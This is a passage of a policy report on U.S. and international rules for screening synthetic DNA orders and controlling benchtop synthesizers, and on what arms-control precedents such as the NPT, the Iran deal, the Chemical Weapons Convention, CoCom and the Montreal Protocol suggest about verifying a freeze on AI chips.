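The United States relied on voluntary guidance for years. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the country's policy as a series of reactions that began after researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. In 2024 the White House made it a condition of federal life-science funding that scientists buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from companies that followed its screening framework. These companies had to check orders and customers, report suspicious purchases, keep records and protect their data, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). They also had to declare that they were complying, but the framework did not require anyone to verify the declaration.

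A stricter version of the DNA screening framework was due on 13 October 2026. Eleven days earlier, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that officials had not issued the guidance companies needed to apply it. On 5 November, the White House replaced the framework, 15 months after President Trump's deadline.

Under the new U.S. policy, federally funded life scientists may buy DNA only from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. A supplier must check every order of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Under the old framework, suppliers checked stretches of 200 letters. Suppliers must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records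 for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers by imitating malicious buyers. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

These penalties are serious, but they apply only to people who take federal money. A private laboratory can still buy from a company that does not screen. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and any later president can change it. NIST must do much of the work, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the agency will have enough money (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

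Congress could extend screening to all DNA companies. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require it. The bill also provides for audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House has a similar bill. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills early in its next term and to cover resellers and benchtop manufacturers as well.

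The June 2026 open letter from AI leaders, the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), was meant to support such legislation. It calls for mandatory screening of orders for DNA, checks on orders for "the equipment needed to make" it, and records that investigators can use. Besides Altman and Amodei, the signatories include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, the Nobel laureate David Baker, several former defence officials, and the heads of two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher known for his scepticism about claims for AI, also signed. The letter attracted such different people partly because it says the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

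#### Other countries

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. IFP describes the act as largely deregulatory, with DNA screening as an important exception. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the government has since made mandatory screening a priority. IFP cites a study which found that a British mandate would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, mostly by making a pandemic less likely. Any such figure depends heavily on guesses about how often screening would prevent a pandemic.

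IFP credits China's leading DNA companies with significant steps on biosecurity, but mentions no Chinese mandate among the screening laws governments have passed or proposed. China's 2021 Biosecurity Law comes closer to controlling equipment. It requires buyers of equipment on an official list to register it so that the authorities can trace it, and bars private individuals from owning it. How restrictive these rules are depends on what officials put on the list.

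American rules can also influence companies abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening program because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. This works only as long as foreign companies want American customers.

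The main international rules on equipment come from the Australia Group, which governments set up in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons. Members agree on a common list of items to control and apply it through their own export laws. Besides advanced synthesizers, the list includes large fermenters, some freeze-dryers and equipment for high-containment laboratories. Exporters need a licence, which a government can grant if the buyer is legitimate. If one member refuses a sale, the others are supposed to consult it before approving a similar one. The group has no treaty or inspectors, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it.

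The United States may soon restrict investment too. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed barring Americans from investing in companies that make biomanufacturing equipment or automate laboratories in China and a few other countries (Arnold & Porter, *U.S. Treasury Department And China's MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions*, 2026). China's commerce ministry has proposed its own limits on biotechnology deals. Like the export controls on chips, these measures could encourage each country to build its own supply.

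### Would screening by 80 per cent of companies be enough?

IFP argues that screening could greatly reduce the risk even if a fifth of companies did not take part. It wants more than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to be checking both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

The target comes partly from a model that Sentinel Bio built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. In the model, a malicious buyer may give up before ordering, find a company that does not screen, or place an order that a company catches. A buyer who fails can try again unless the police intervene or the buyer gives up. Raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing in the model, but the benefits increase rapidly once coverage passes 50 or 60 per cent.

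A simplified version shows why. Suppose a buyer picks companies at random, a share *c* of them screen orders, and screening catches a dangerous order with probability *e*. An order then succeeds with probability *s* = 1 − *ce*. If, after each failure, the buyer is arrested or gives up with probability *r*, the chance of eventual success is *s*/(*s* + *ce* × *r*). The table assumes that *e* is 90 per cent.

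| Companies that screen | Buyer never stops | 10% chance of stopping after each failure | 50% chance | Always stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 96% | 84% | 73% |
| 50% | 100% | 92% | 71% | 55% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 44% | 28% |
| 100% | 100% | 53% | 18% | 10% |

At 80 per cent coverage, a buyer with a 50 per cent chance of giving up after each failure succeeds 44 per cent of the time, and one who never gives up eventually succeeds. The coverage target therefore depends on what happens after a company refuses an order. If companies turned suspicious customers away without telling anyone, even universal screening would only delay a persistent one. The new American policy helps because it requires screeners to report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

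The claim also depends on buyers not knowing which companies screen. A buyer who knew would go to one that did not, and coverage of 95 per cent would be little better than 50. IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of companies that screen. But scientists with federal grants need to know which suppliers are certified, and thousands of people can hardly keep that secret. A law covering every supplier in a country would largely remove the problem there, since buyers would have to assume that any of them might screen.

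IFP's evidence for deterrence is mainly the fall in car thefts in cities where some cars had hidden trackers. Car thieves steal repeatedly for modest profits, so a small rise in the risk of arrest can change their behaviour. A terrorist planning one attack might accept a much higher risk, but a group that fears discovery might avoid any purchase that could expose its plan. The published results also cover only mail-order gene-length DNA.

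None of this would stop a determined state. It could exempt its laboratories from screening or make its own DNA, and any reports would go to its own police. It may also already keep live pathogens, which IFP considers about as important to secure as synthetic DNA. The 80 per cent target is a reasonable goal for stopping individuals and small groups, and IFP presents it as one of several layers of defence.

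### What a freeze would add

A freeze would have to control the machines themselves, starting with a register of who owns them. The new American policy does not attempt this. It applies only to new machines, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones. Gronvall worries that people could still misuse the machines already in laboratories. Under a freeze, governments would have to register, retire or modify those machines too, or accept them as a permanent exception.

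The policy goes further on locks by requiring new benchtop machines to run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. The machines may work offline only in limited circumstances and under conditions that NIST has verified. This resembles Srimokla and Petrie's design, in which a regulator could stop every machine by withholding its signature, except that here a screener approves each job.

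Locks that reliably stop machines from making dangerous sequences would weaken the case for a freeze, so supporters of a freeze would have to argue that locks will fail. Transformer expects tamper-proof screening on these machines to be difficult, while IFP thinks modern cryptography can make it work even without an internet connection. Neither can point to a lock that has withstood a determined owner for decades. The list of dangerous sequences would also need updating for as long as a machine ran, but some manufacturers will go out of business. If regulators let machines run only with current updates, their machines would gradually stop working, much as they would under a freeze.

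Governments could also track supplies, a method that has exposed a secret biological programme before. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to feed bacteria in laboratories. This was far more than its hospitals could have needed. Iraq could not account for much of it, and in 1995 it admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin. The inspectors had extraordinary powers because Iraq had just lost a war, and few governments would grant such powers voluntarily.

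The most advanced synthesizers use supplies specific to their manufacturer. These are more distinctive than growth medium, so an unexplained rise in one laboratory's purchases would be easy to notice. Smuggled supplies would be harder to catch. American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire. A country with its own biotechnology industry could probably make the enzymes itself.

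Inspectors would also have to check laboratories for unregistered machines. They could visit registered owners on a schedule, compare each machine's log with its use of supplies, and check that nobody had altered the lock. In countries with working biosafety offices, this would extend existing duties, though Kevin Esvelt of MIT already expects the new screening policy to create an enormous amount of work for the officials who run those offices. Finding unregistered laboratories would be harder, and states have tried for fifty years to agree on how to find those that belong to governments.

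### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and nearly 190 states have joined it. Members may not develop, make or keep biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment designed to use such agents as weapons. The convention has no verification system. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or one of its allies may have a veto. No state used this procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation.

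The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant.

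Western governments had suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they learned its scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that suggested weapons work, such as chambers for testing aerosols, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Russia then agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

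A freeze on benchtop synthesizers would not have prevented the Soviet biological weapons programme. Soviet scientists worked mostly with natural pathogens and large fermenters, and the state could build what it could not buy. The failure to detect the programme is more relevant to enforcing a freeze. The programme involved dozens of sites and thousands of witnesses, yet it lasted until the government changed. A state hiding a few synthesizers would need only a small fraction as many people.

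Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted routine visits and allowed investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, which ended the talks because they required consensus. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose both commercial secrets and defences against biological attack. Supporters thought that an imperfect system was better than none.

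Members instead exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, and many do not submit them. The convention has about four permanent staff. In 2022 the members set up a working group whose agenda includes verification, but in December 2024 it failed to agree even on modest steps such as a body to review new science. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. No public test of such a system appears to have taken place. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

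### Lawful and unlawful work in the same laboratory

Inspectors of biological sites have trouble knowing what would count as evidence, because the Biological Weapons Convention judges work by its purpose and they cannot tell the purpose from the equipment. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory may both grow a dangerous bacterium in large tanks. Scientists developing a treatment also need the pathogen to test it on. Because bacteria multiply quickly, a government could keep a small culture and produce a large amount only when it wanted to, leaving inspectors no stockpile to count.

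A recent American policy has the same difficulty. In July 2026 the government banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers certain experiments that could make a biological agent more harmful. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the policy no longer relies mainly on a list of pathogens and applies to any agent if the work has a substantial risk of certain outcomes. Institutions must therefore assess all their life-science research, including work that nobody had considered dangerous. Expert committees can make such judgments about colleagues who cooperate, but foreign inspectors would have to make them about people who might be lying.

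Advocates of verification reply that inspectors do not need to prove intent from a single visit. They can compare a site's declared work with its staff, purchases, waste and production capacity, and ask about anything that does not fit. In Iraq, the quantity of growth medium was suspicious even though every tonne had a possible civilian use. Modern sequencing can also identify traces of organisms on laboratory surfaces. A state could clean the site or invent explanations, but it would have to keep its account consistent for years, and each inconsistency would give inspectors a reason to return. Critics answer that samples can reveal a company's secrets and that finding no violations could give false reassurance. Russia's accusations in 2022 suggest that states might also use inspections to harass rivals.

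An equipment freeze would have one advantage over the convention. If an agreement banned synthesizers above a certain capability, an inspector who found one would not have to show what its owner meant to do with it. But the inspector would first have to find it, and a benchtop machine is easy to move.

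## What do earlier arms-control regimes and technology bans show?

No earlier agreement has stopped the leading powers for several decades from making something both highly profitable and militarily important. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states at nine, but it let the strongest states keep their weapons. Western export controls denied advanced computers to the Soviet bloc for more than forty years, while Western companies built better ones for everyone else. The Montreal Protocol shut down a profitable chemical industry worldwide, but manufacturers had substitutes to sell. The results depended mainly on how easily outsiders could see the technology, how much civilians needed it, and whether anyone would punish violations.

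### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their arsenals but had to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check its nuclear sites. In return, it kept the right to use nuclear energy peacefully. The five do not have to accept inspections, although all have volunteered some civilian sites, according to the Arms Control Association.

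The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. It now has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that each of the three deadlocked over a single regional issue, most recently Iran. Despite these failures, the treaty is still in force after 56 years, which is good evidence that an arms-control agreement can last for decades.

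It has done much less to restrain the states that already had nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Those two countries held 90 per cent of the world's 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

An AI freeze would have to bind the United States and China, which lead the field, so agreements between superpowers are in one way a closer precedent than the NPT. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build such defences. Unlike AI hardware, these systems had no civilian customers, and satellites could see the large radars they needed.

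### Counting uranium and counting chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks a state's nuclear material much as an auditor checks a company's accounts. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the government's reports, measure the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. For each accounting period, they add deliveries to the opening stock, subtract shipments, and compare the result with the stock they find. They call any difference "material unaccounted for".

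Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the smallest amount that might be enough for a bomb. The IAEA's glossary puts this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. How often inspectors check depends on how quickly a government could turn the material into bomb parts. That would take seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

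Powders and liquids are hard to measure exactly. At a plant handling 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* revisits Miller's argument that the agency cannot meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants.

AI chips would be easier to count, because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number. But inspectors would have less time to react if someone misused them. Under MIRI's limits, a large data centre could complete a banned training run in little more than a day, so monthly visits would be far too infrequent. Some of the concealment methods in the IAEA's glossary would also work with chips. An operator could replace missing chips with dummies, or borrow chips from another site for an inspection. Inspectors would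 have to check each chip's identity, and sometimes visit several sites at once.

### What the inspectors missed

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that it had a secret weapons programme. By then Iraq had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. For two decades the IAEA had concentrated on declared material at declared sites, although its legal authority went further. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, scientists worked on the secret programme close to buildings that inspectors visited.

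The agency then began checking whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to every building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two. Inspectors can also take environmental samples elsewhere. States must report their research on making nuclear fuel and their production of sensitive equipment.

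Each state chooses whether to accept the protocol. By June 2025, 28 years after its adoption, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had accepted it, leaving almost a quarter outside it (IAEA, 2025). The agency also largely missed Al-Kibar, a Syrian site that Israel bombed in 2007.

Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on nuclear material that it already monitored. Koopmanschap and Barten see the same mistake in current AI proposals, which concentrate on chips that inspectors already monitor. An AI agreement should give inspectors the right to search for undeclared chips from the start, because states with something to hide could refuse to accept that right in a separate agreement later.

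#### Leaving the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1993 the IAEA found that it had broken its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021). A state must give three months' notice to leave the NPT. North Korea gave notice that same year, but suspended it one day before it took effect. It left in January 2003, claiming that only that one day of the notice period remained, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

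CSIS points out that no state has produced nuclear weapons while under NPT safeguards. But North Korea built up much of its nuclear industry as a member and then left, and the Security Council did not stop it. The twelve months' notice of withdrawal in MIRI's draft would help only if the other members were willing to act.

#### Khan's supply network

Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, got around export controls by buying parts. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took home designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and knowledge of who supplied the components. Pakistan then bought many of these components from European companies, some of which argued that the rules covered only complete centrifuges.

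From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It later had parts made at a factory in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts to Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme two months later. By then the network had operated for about fifteen years. Even with designs and a willing supplier, Libya had not managed to build a working enrichment plant.

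A similar network could hardly copy an EUV machine, but older chipmaking equipment has more suppliers, so a freeze would also need to control that equipment's components. Chemical DNA synthesizers would be even easier to copy from parts.

### Iran's one-year margin

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the clearest precedent for designing an agreement around breakout time. American officials estimated that Iran could enrich enough uranium for one bomb in two or three months. They wanted to extend that breakout time to at least a year, long enough for other governments to notice and respond.

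A simplified formula for the time is *T* = (*W* − *S*)/*R*, where *W* is the enrichment work one bomb requires, *S* is the work already done on the existing stock, and *R* is the work the centrifuges can do each year. The deal reduced *R* by cutting the centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium. It reduced *S* by limiting the stock to 300 kilograms at no more than 3.67 per cent enrichment. Starting from natural uranium, a bomb takes about 5,000 units of work. An old Iranian centrifuge did about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them would have needed roughly thirteen months.

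In an AI agreement, chips would correspond to centrifuges, and existing models and training methods to the stock of uranium. Iran could ship its uranium abroad, but negotiators of an AI agreement could not do this with models and training methods, and they would have no reliable figure for *W*.

The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, but President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That stockpile contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

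Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and they have been at war with Iran since February 2026. Inspectors have had no access to the key sites since the strikes of June 2025, though they visited the Bushehr power plant in September. The IAEA says it can no longer confirm that Iran has kept its nuclear material in peaceful use. Its board referred Iran to the Security Council that September, for the first time in twenty years. In October, Iran's parliament put withdrawal from the NPT on its agenda, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*.

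The Iran deal failed for political reasons while its technical design was working. An AI freeze with equally good verification could fail the same way if a new American president rejected it. Negotiators also did not intend the deal to last for decades. Its limit on centrifuges was due to expire after ten years and its limit on the uranium stock after fifteen.

### The treaty or American protection?

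In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Israel, India and Pakistan are weaker examples of the treaty failing than North Korea because they never joined it, and Israel probably had a bomb before the treaty came into force. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

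The small number of nuclear states does not prove that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked. A state with no interest in the bomb loses little by joining, so membership may result from restraint rather than cause it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* finds varied results in 13 studies that tried to separate the two explanations. CSIS still thinks the treaty probably helped, because inspectors uncovered information that other states could use to justify sanctions or threats. Fear of discovery may also have stopped some states from starting programmes, though the number cannot be known.

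Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article, argues that American power did far more than the treaty to limit nuclear proliferation. It says most American allies stopped short of nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them, and Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain. An overwhelming majority of South Koreans now want nuclear weapons, which the article attributes to similar doubts.

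Good evidence supports part of this argument. American pressure helped end a South Korean weapons programme in the 1970s and a Taiwanese one in 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist defected to the United States. But Britain and France built bombs despite being American allies. Neutral Sweden and Switzerland abandoned their weapons plans without a formal guarantee, and South Africa gave up its bombs without one.

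Among close allies, American protection therefore probably mattered more than the treaty, but it explains much less elsewhere. The two also reinforced each other. A country that felt safe under American protection could still fear that its neighbours were building a bomb, and inspections reduced that fear. It was also easier for American diplomats to ask an ally to keep a promise that nearly every other state had made than to demand a special concession.

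Another explanation is more encouraging for an AI agreement. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists whose work CSIS discusses, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep their allies from getting nuclear weapons. If the United States and China both wanted an AI freeze, they could put similar pressure on smaller states. Scher and colleagues propose also offering those states security and access to AI infrastructure.

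A security guarantee mainly removes one reason to want a weapon, the fear of attack. Countries also want AI chips for economic growth, which military protection would not provide. Neither the United States nor China could rely on a third country to protect it if the other cheated.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is stricter than the NPT because it bans the weapons for everyone, including the great powers. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it also has its own inspectors, who watched members destroy all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

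Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories, and the rules are strictest for substances most easily turned into weapons. This lets companies keep making useful chemicals under supervision. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none has ever done so. Governments might also leave such a right unused in an AI agreement if they feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

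Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017 and dropped chlorine several times. Russia vetoed an extension of the mandate for investigators from the United Nations and the convention's inspectorate after they blamed Syria. The Syrian government fell in December 2024. In February 2026 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was still calling for international help to destroy the leftover weapons.

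Chlorine was especially hard to control because countries need it to treat drinking water. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its use as a weapon but cannot ban the substance itself. Benchtop synthesizers raise a similar problem because they too have both harmless and dangerous uses.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a remarkable success, even with Syria's violations. But armed forces had come to see poison gas as much less useful than other weapons, partly because well-equipped troops can protect themselves from it. The old stockpiles were also expensive and dangerous to store. Giving up AI chips would be a much larger sacrifice for a great power.

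### Cold War computers

The United States and its allies began coordinating their controls on exports to communist countries in 1949 through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The group was informal, met in Paris and had no treaty. Members agreed on lists of equipment to restrict, including computers and precision machine tools, and applied the lists through their own laws. Exceptions needed unanimous approval.

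The Soviet Union copied IBM's mainframe computers and bought others through front companies. CoCom's best-known failure came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the rules for profit and sold the Soviet Union machine-tool equipment that it could use to make quieter submarine propellers. The American government did not confirm the sales until years later.

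By the 1980s Soviet computing was many years behind the West. CoCom's export controls probably contributed to the delay, but poor economic planning and the decision to copy old foreign designs also held it back, so nobody can say how many of those years were due to the controls. CoCom dissolved in 1994, after the Soviet threat had disappeared.

CoCom is the closest precedent for controlling a profitable, militarily useful technology for decades, but it kept that technology only from the West's rivals. IBM could still sell to most of the rich world and develop faster machines. Western companies lost some exports under CoCom, whereas a freeze on AI chips would eliminate much of Nvidia's and TSMC's business. Today's controls on chip exports to China are more like CoCom than like a freeze.

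Officials also had to loosen export limits on computers because much faster machines had become common. In 1996, American companies needed a licence to sell a computer capable of more than 7 billion theoretical operations per second to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China. By 2002, the limit was 190 billion, 27 times as high. A worldwide halt in production would prevent this problem, though better training methods would still make limits on hardware less effective.

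### CFCs and their substitutes

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that governments can phase out a profitable product worldwide. Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, but the gases destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Rich countries had to stop nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Every UN member has joined. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and members stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the agreement, which gave those countries a strong reason to join.

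DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, at first opposed regulation, then supported a phase-out once it expected to sell replacements. Customers could still buy refrigerators. CFCs had little military importance, and the Montreal Protocol allowed exemptions for essential uses.

A serious violation came to light in 2018, when researchers reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although countries claimed to have stopped making it. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan traced roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Scientists had found the problem without entering a Chinese factory, but they could not detect AI chips this way because the chips release no identifying gas.

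Like the Montreal Protocol, the hardwired pause would give manufacturers something else to sell, in this case inference-only chips, so it is more likely to win industry support than a simple production halt. But these chips would not do everything that current chips do, whereas a refrigerator with a new coolant does the same job as before.

### When scientists held back

Biologists have sometimes paused their own work. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues not to carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group worried, for example, about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* describes the letter as the first of its kind in the history of science.

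Nobody is known to have broken the pause. It lasted about eight months, until scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with safety precautions. The field was small, researchers depended on a few public funders, and the biotechnology industry had barely begun. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short pause before an industry forms, but a poor one for restraining AI companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

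From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It halted 21 projects, then let 10 of them continue. The pause applied only to government funding and did not cover private or foreign laboratories. Officials replaced it with case-by-case reviews, which shows how easily they can end a restriction that rests on an administrative decision. In 2026 the government introduced a broader funding ban.

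#### Cloning and gene editing

Limits on human cloning have lasted longer. The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that scientists could clone an adult mammal, and dozens of countries have since outlawed using the technique to make a baby. The United States has no federal ban, and the United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration in 2005. Still, nobody has provided credible evidence of a cloned baby in the thirty years since Dolly. The procedure often fails or produces unhealthy animals, few people want it, and it has no obvious military use, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint is due to law.

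Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations can inherit. Many countries ban starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. He did not need a rare machine or a huge budget, and the authorities learned of his work too late to prevent it. Several American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025, so the existing limits may soon face commercial pressure.

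#### Mirror life

The current effort to prevent mirror life aims to stop a technology before anyone can build it. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but living things use mainly one form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that bacteria built entirely from the opposite forms might evade immune systems and spread without natural enemies. The scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells themselves, urged researchers not to create such bacteria.

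Scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade. No company depends on selling one, so there is little to lose by holding back for now. Individual mirror molecules are more attractive because the body breaks them down slowly, so they could make long-lasting drugs. Scientists therefore have to decide how far work on these molecules can go before it makes a complete organism feasible. The effort to prevent mirror bacteria is less than two years old, so it is too early to call it a success.

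### Chips and synthesizers

The longest-lasting controls on valuable technology let powerful countries keep most of its benefits. The NPT allowed nuclear power and left five arsenals in place, CoCom let its members keep their computers, and the Montreal Protocol relied on substitutes. A freeze on AI chips would require the United States and China to give up future profits and military advantages that each expects to be very large. Limiting how chips are used would require them to give up less than halting production would, so it has better precedents, but it also needs more verification.

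This record is discouraging for a production freeze, but it covers only a handful of cases and does not prove that a freeze is impossible. The NPT had no close precedent when states signed it in 1968. Fear of nuclear war helped governments accept inspections that they had previously refused. They might accept an AI freeze if they came to believe that AI threatened their own survival, because its profits and military uses would then be much less attractive.

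Advanced DNA synthesizers are in some ways easier to restrict than AI hardware. Their market is still small, so governments would give up much less by banning more capable machines than by freezing AI. Cloning and mirror life suggest that restraint is easiest at this stage, but He Jiankui's experiment shows the risk of relying on it when one person can do the work. Allowing civilian use under supervision, as chemical factory inspections do, seems a better model for synthesizers than a complete ban.

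The table compares the precedents by the same questions.

| Precedent | Target | Visibility | Civilian value | Who enforced it | How long it held | Who broke it or left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Spread of nuclear weapons | Large plants visible; some secret sites missed | High for nuclear power, none for bombs | IAEA inspectors; states through sanctions and force | Since 1970 | Iraq, Libya and others cheated; North Korea left |
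| 2015 Iran deal | Iranian enrichment | High while inspectors had access | Moderate | IAEA inspectors; threat of sanctions | About three years | United States left; Iran then exceeded the limits |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All chemical weapons | High for declared stocks, low for hidden ones | High for many ingredients, none for the weapons | International inspectors; member states | Since 1997 | Syria |
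| CoCom | Exports of computers and machine tools to communist states | Moderate; smugglers could hide shipments | Very high | National export authorities | 1949 to 1994 | Toshiba Machine, Kongsberg and smugglers |
| Montreal Protocol | Production of CFCs | High; instruments detect the gases in the air | High, but with substitutes | National governments; trade limits | Since 1989 | Illegal producers, notably in eastern China |
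| Recombinant DNA pause | Certain experiments | Low, but a small field | Little at the time | Scientists themselves | About eight months | Nobody known |
| US gain-of-function pause | Federal funding for certain virus experiments | High for grants, low for other work | Some, for vaccines and surveillance | US funding agencies | About three years | Nobody known; 10 projects received exceptions |
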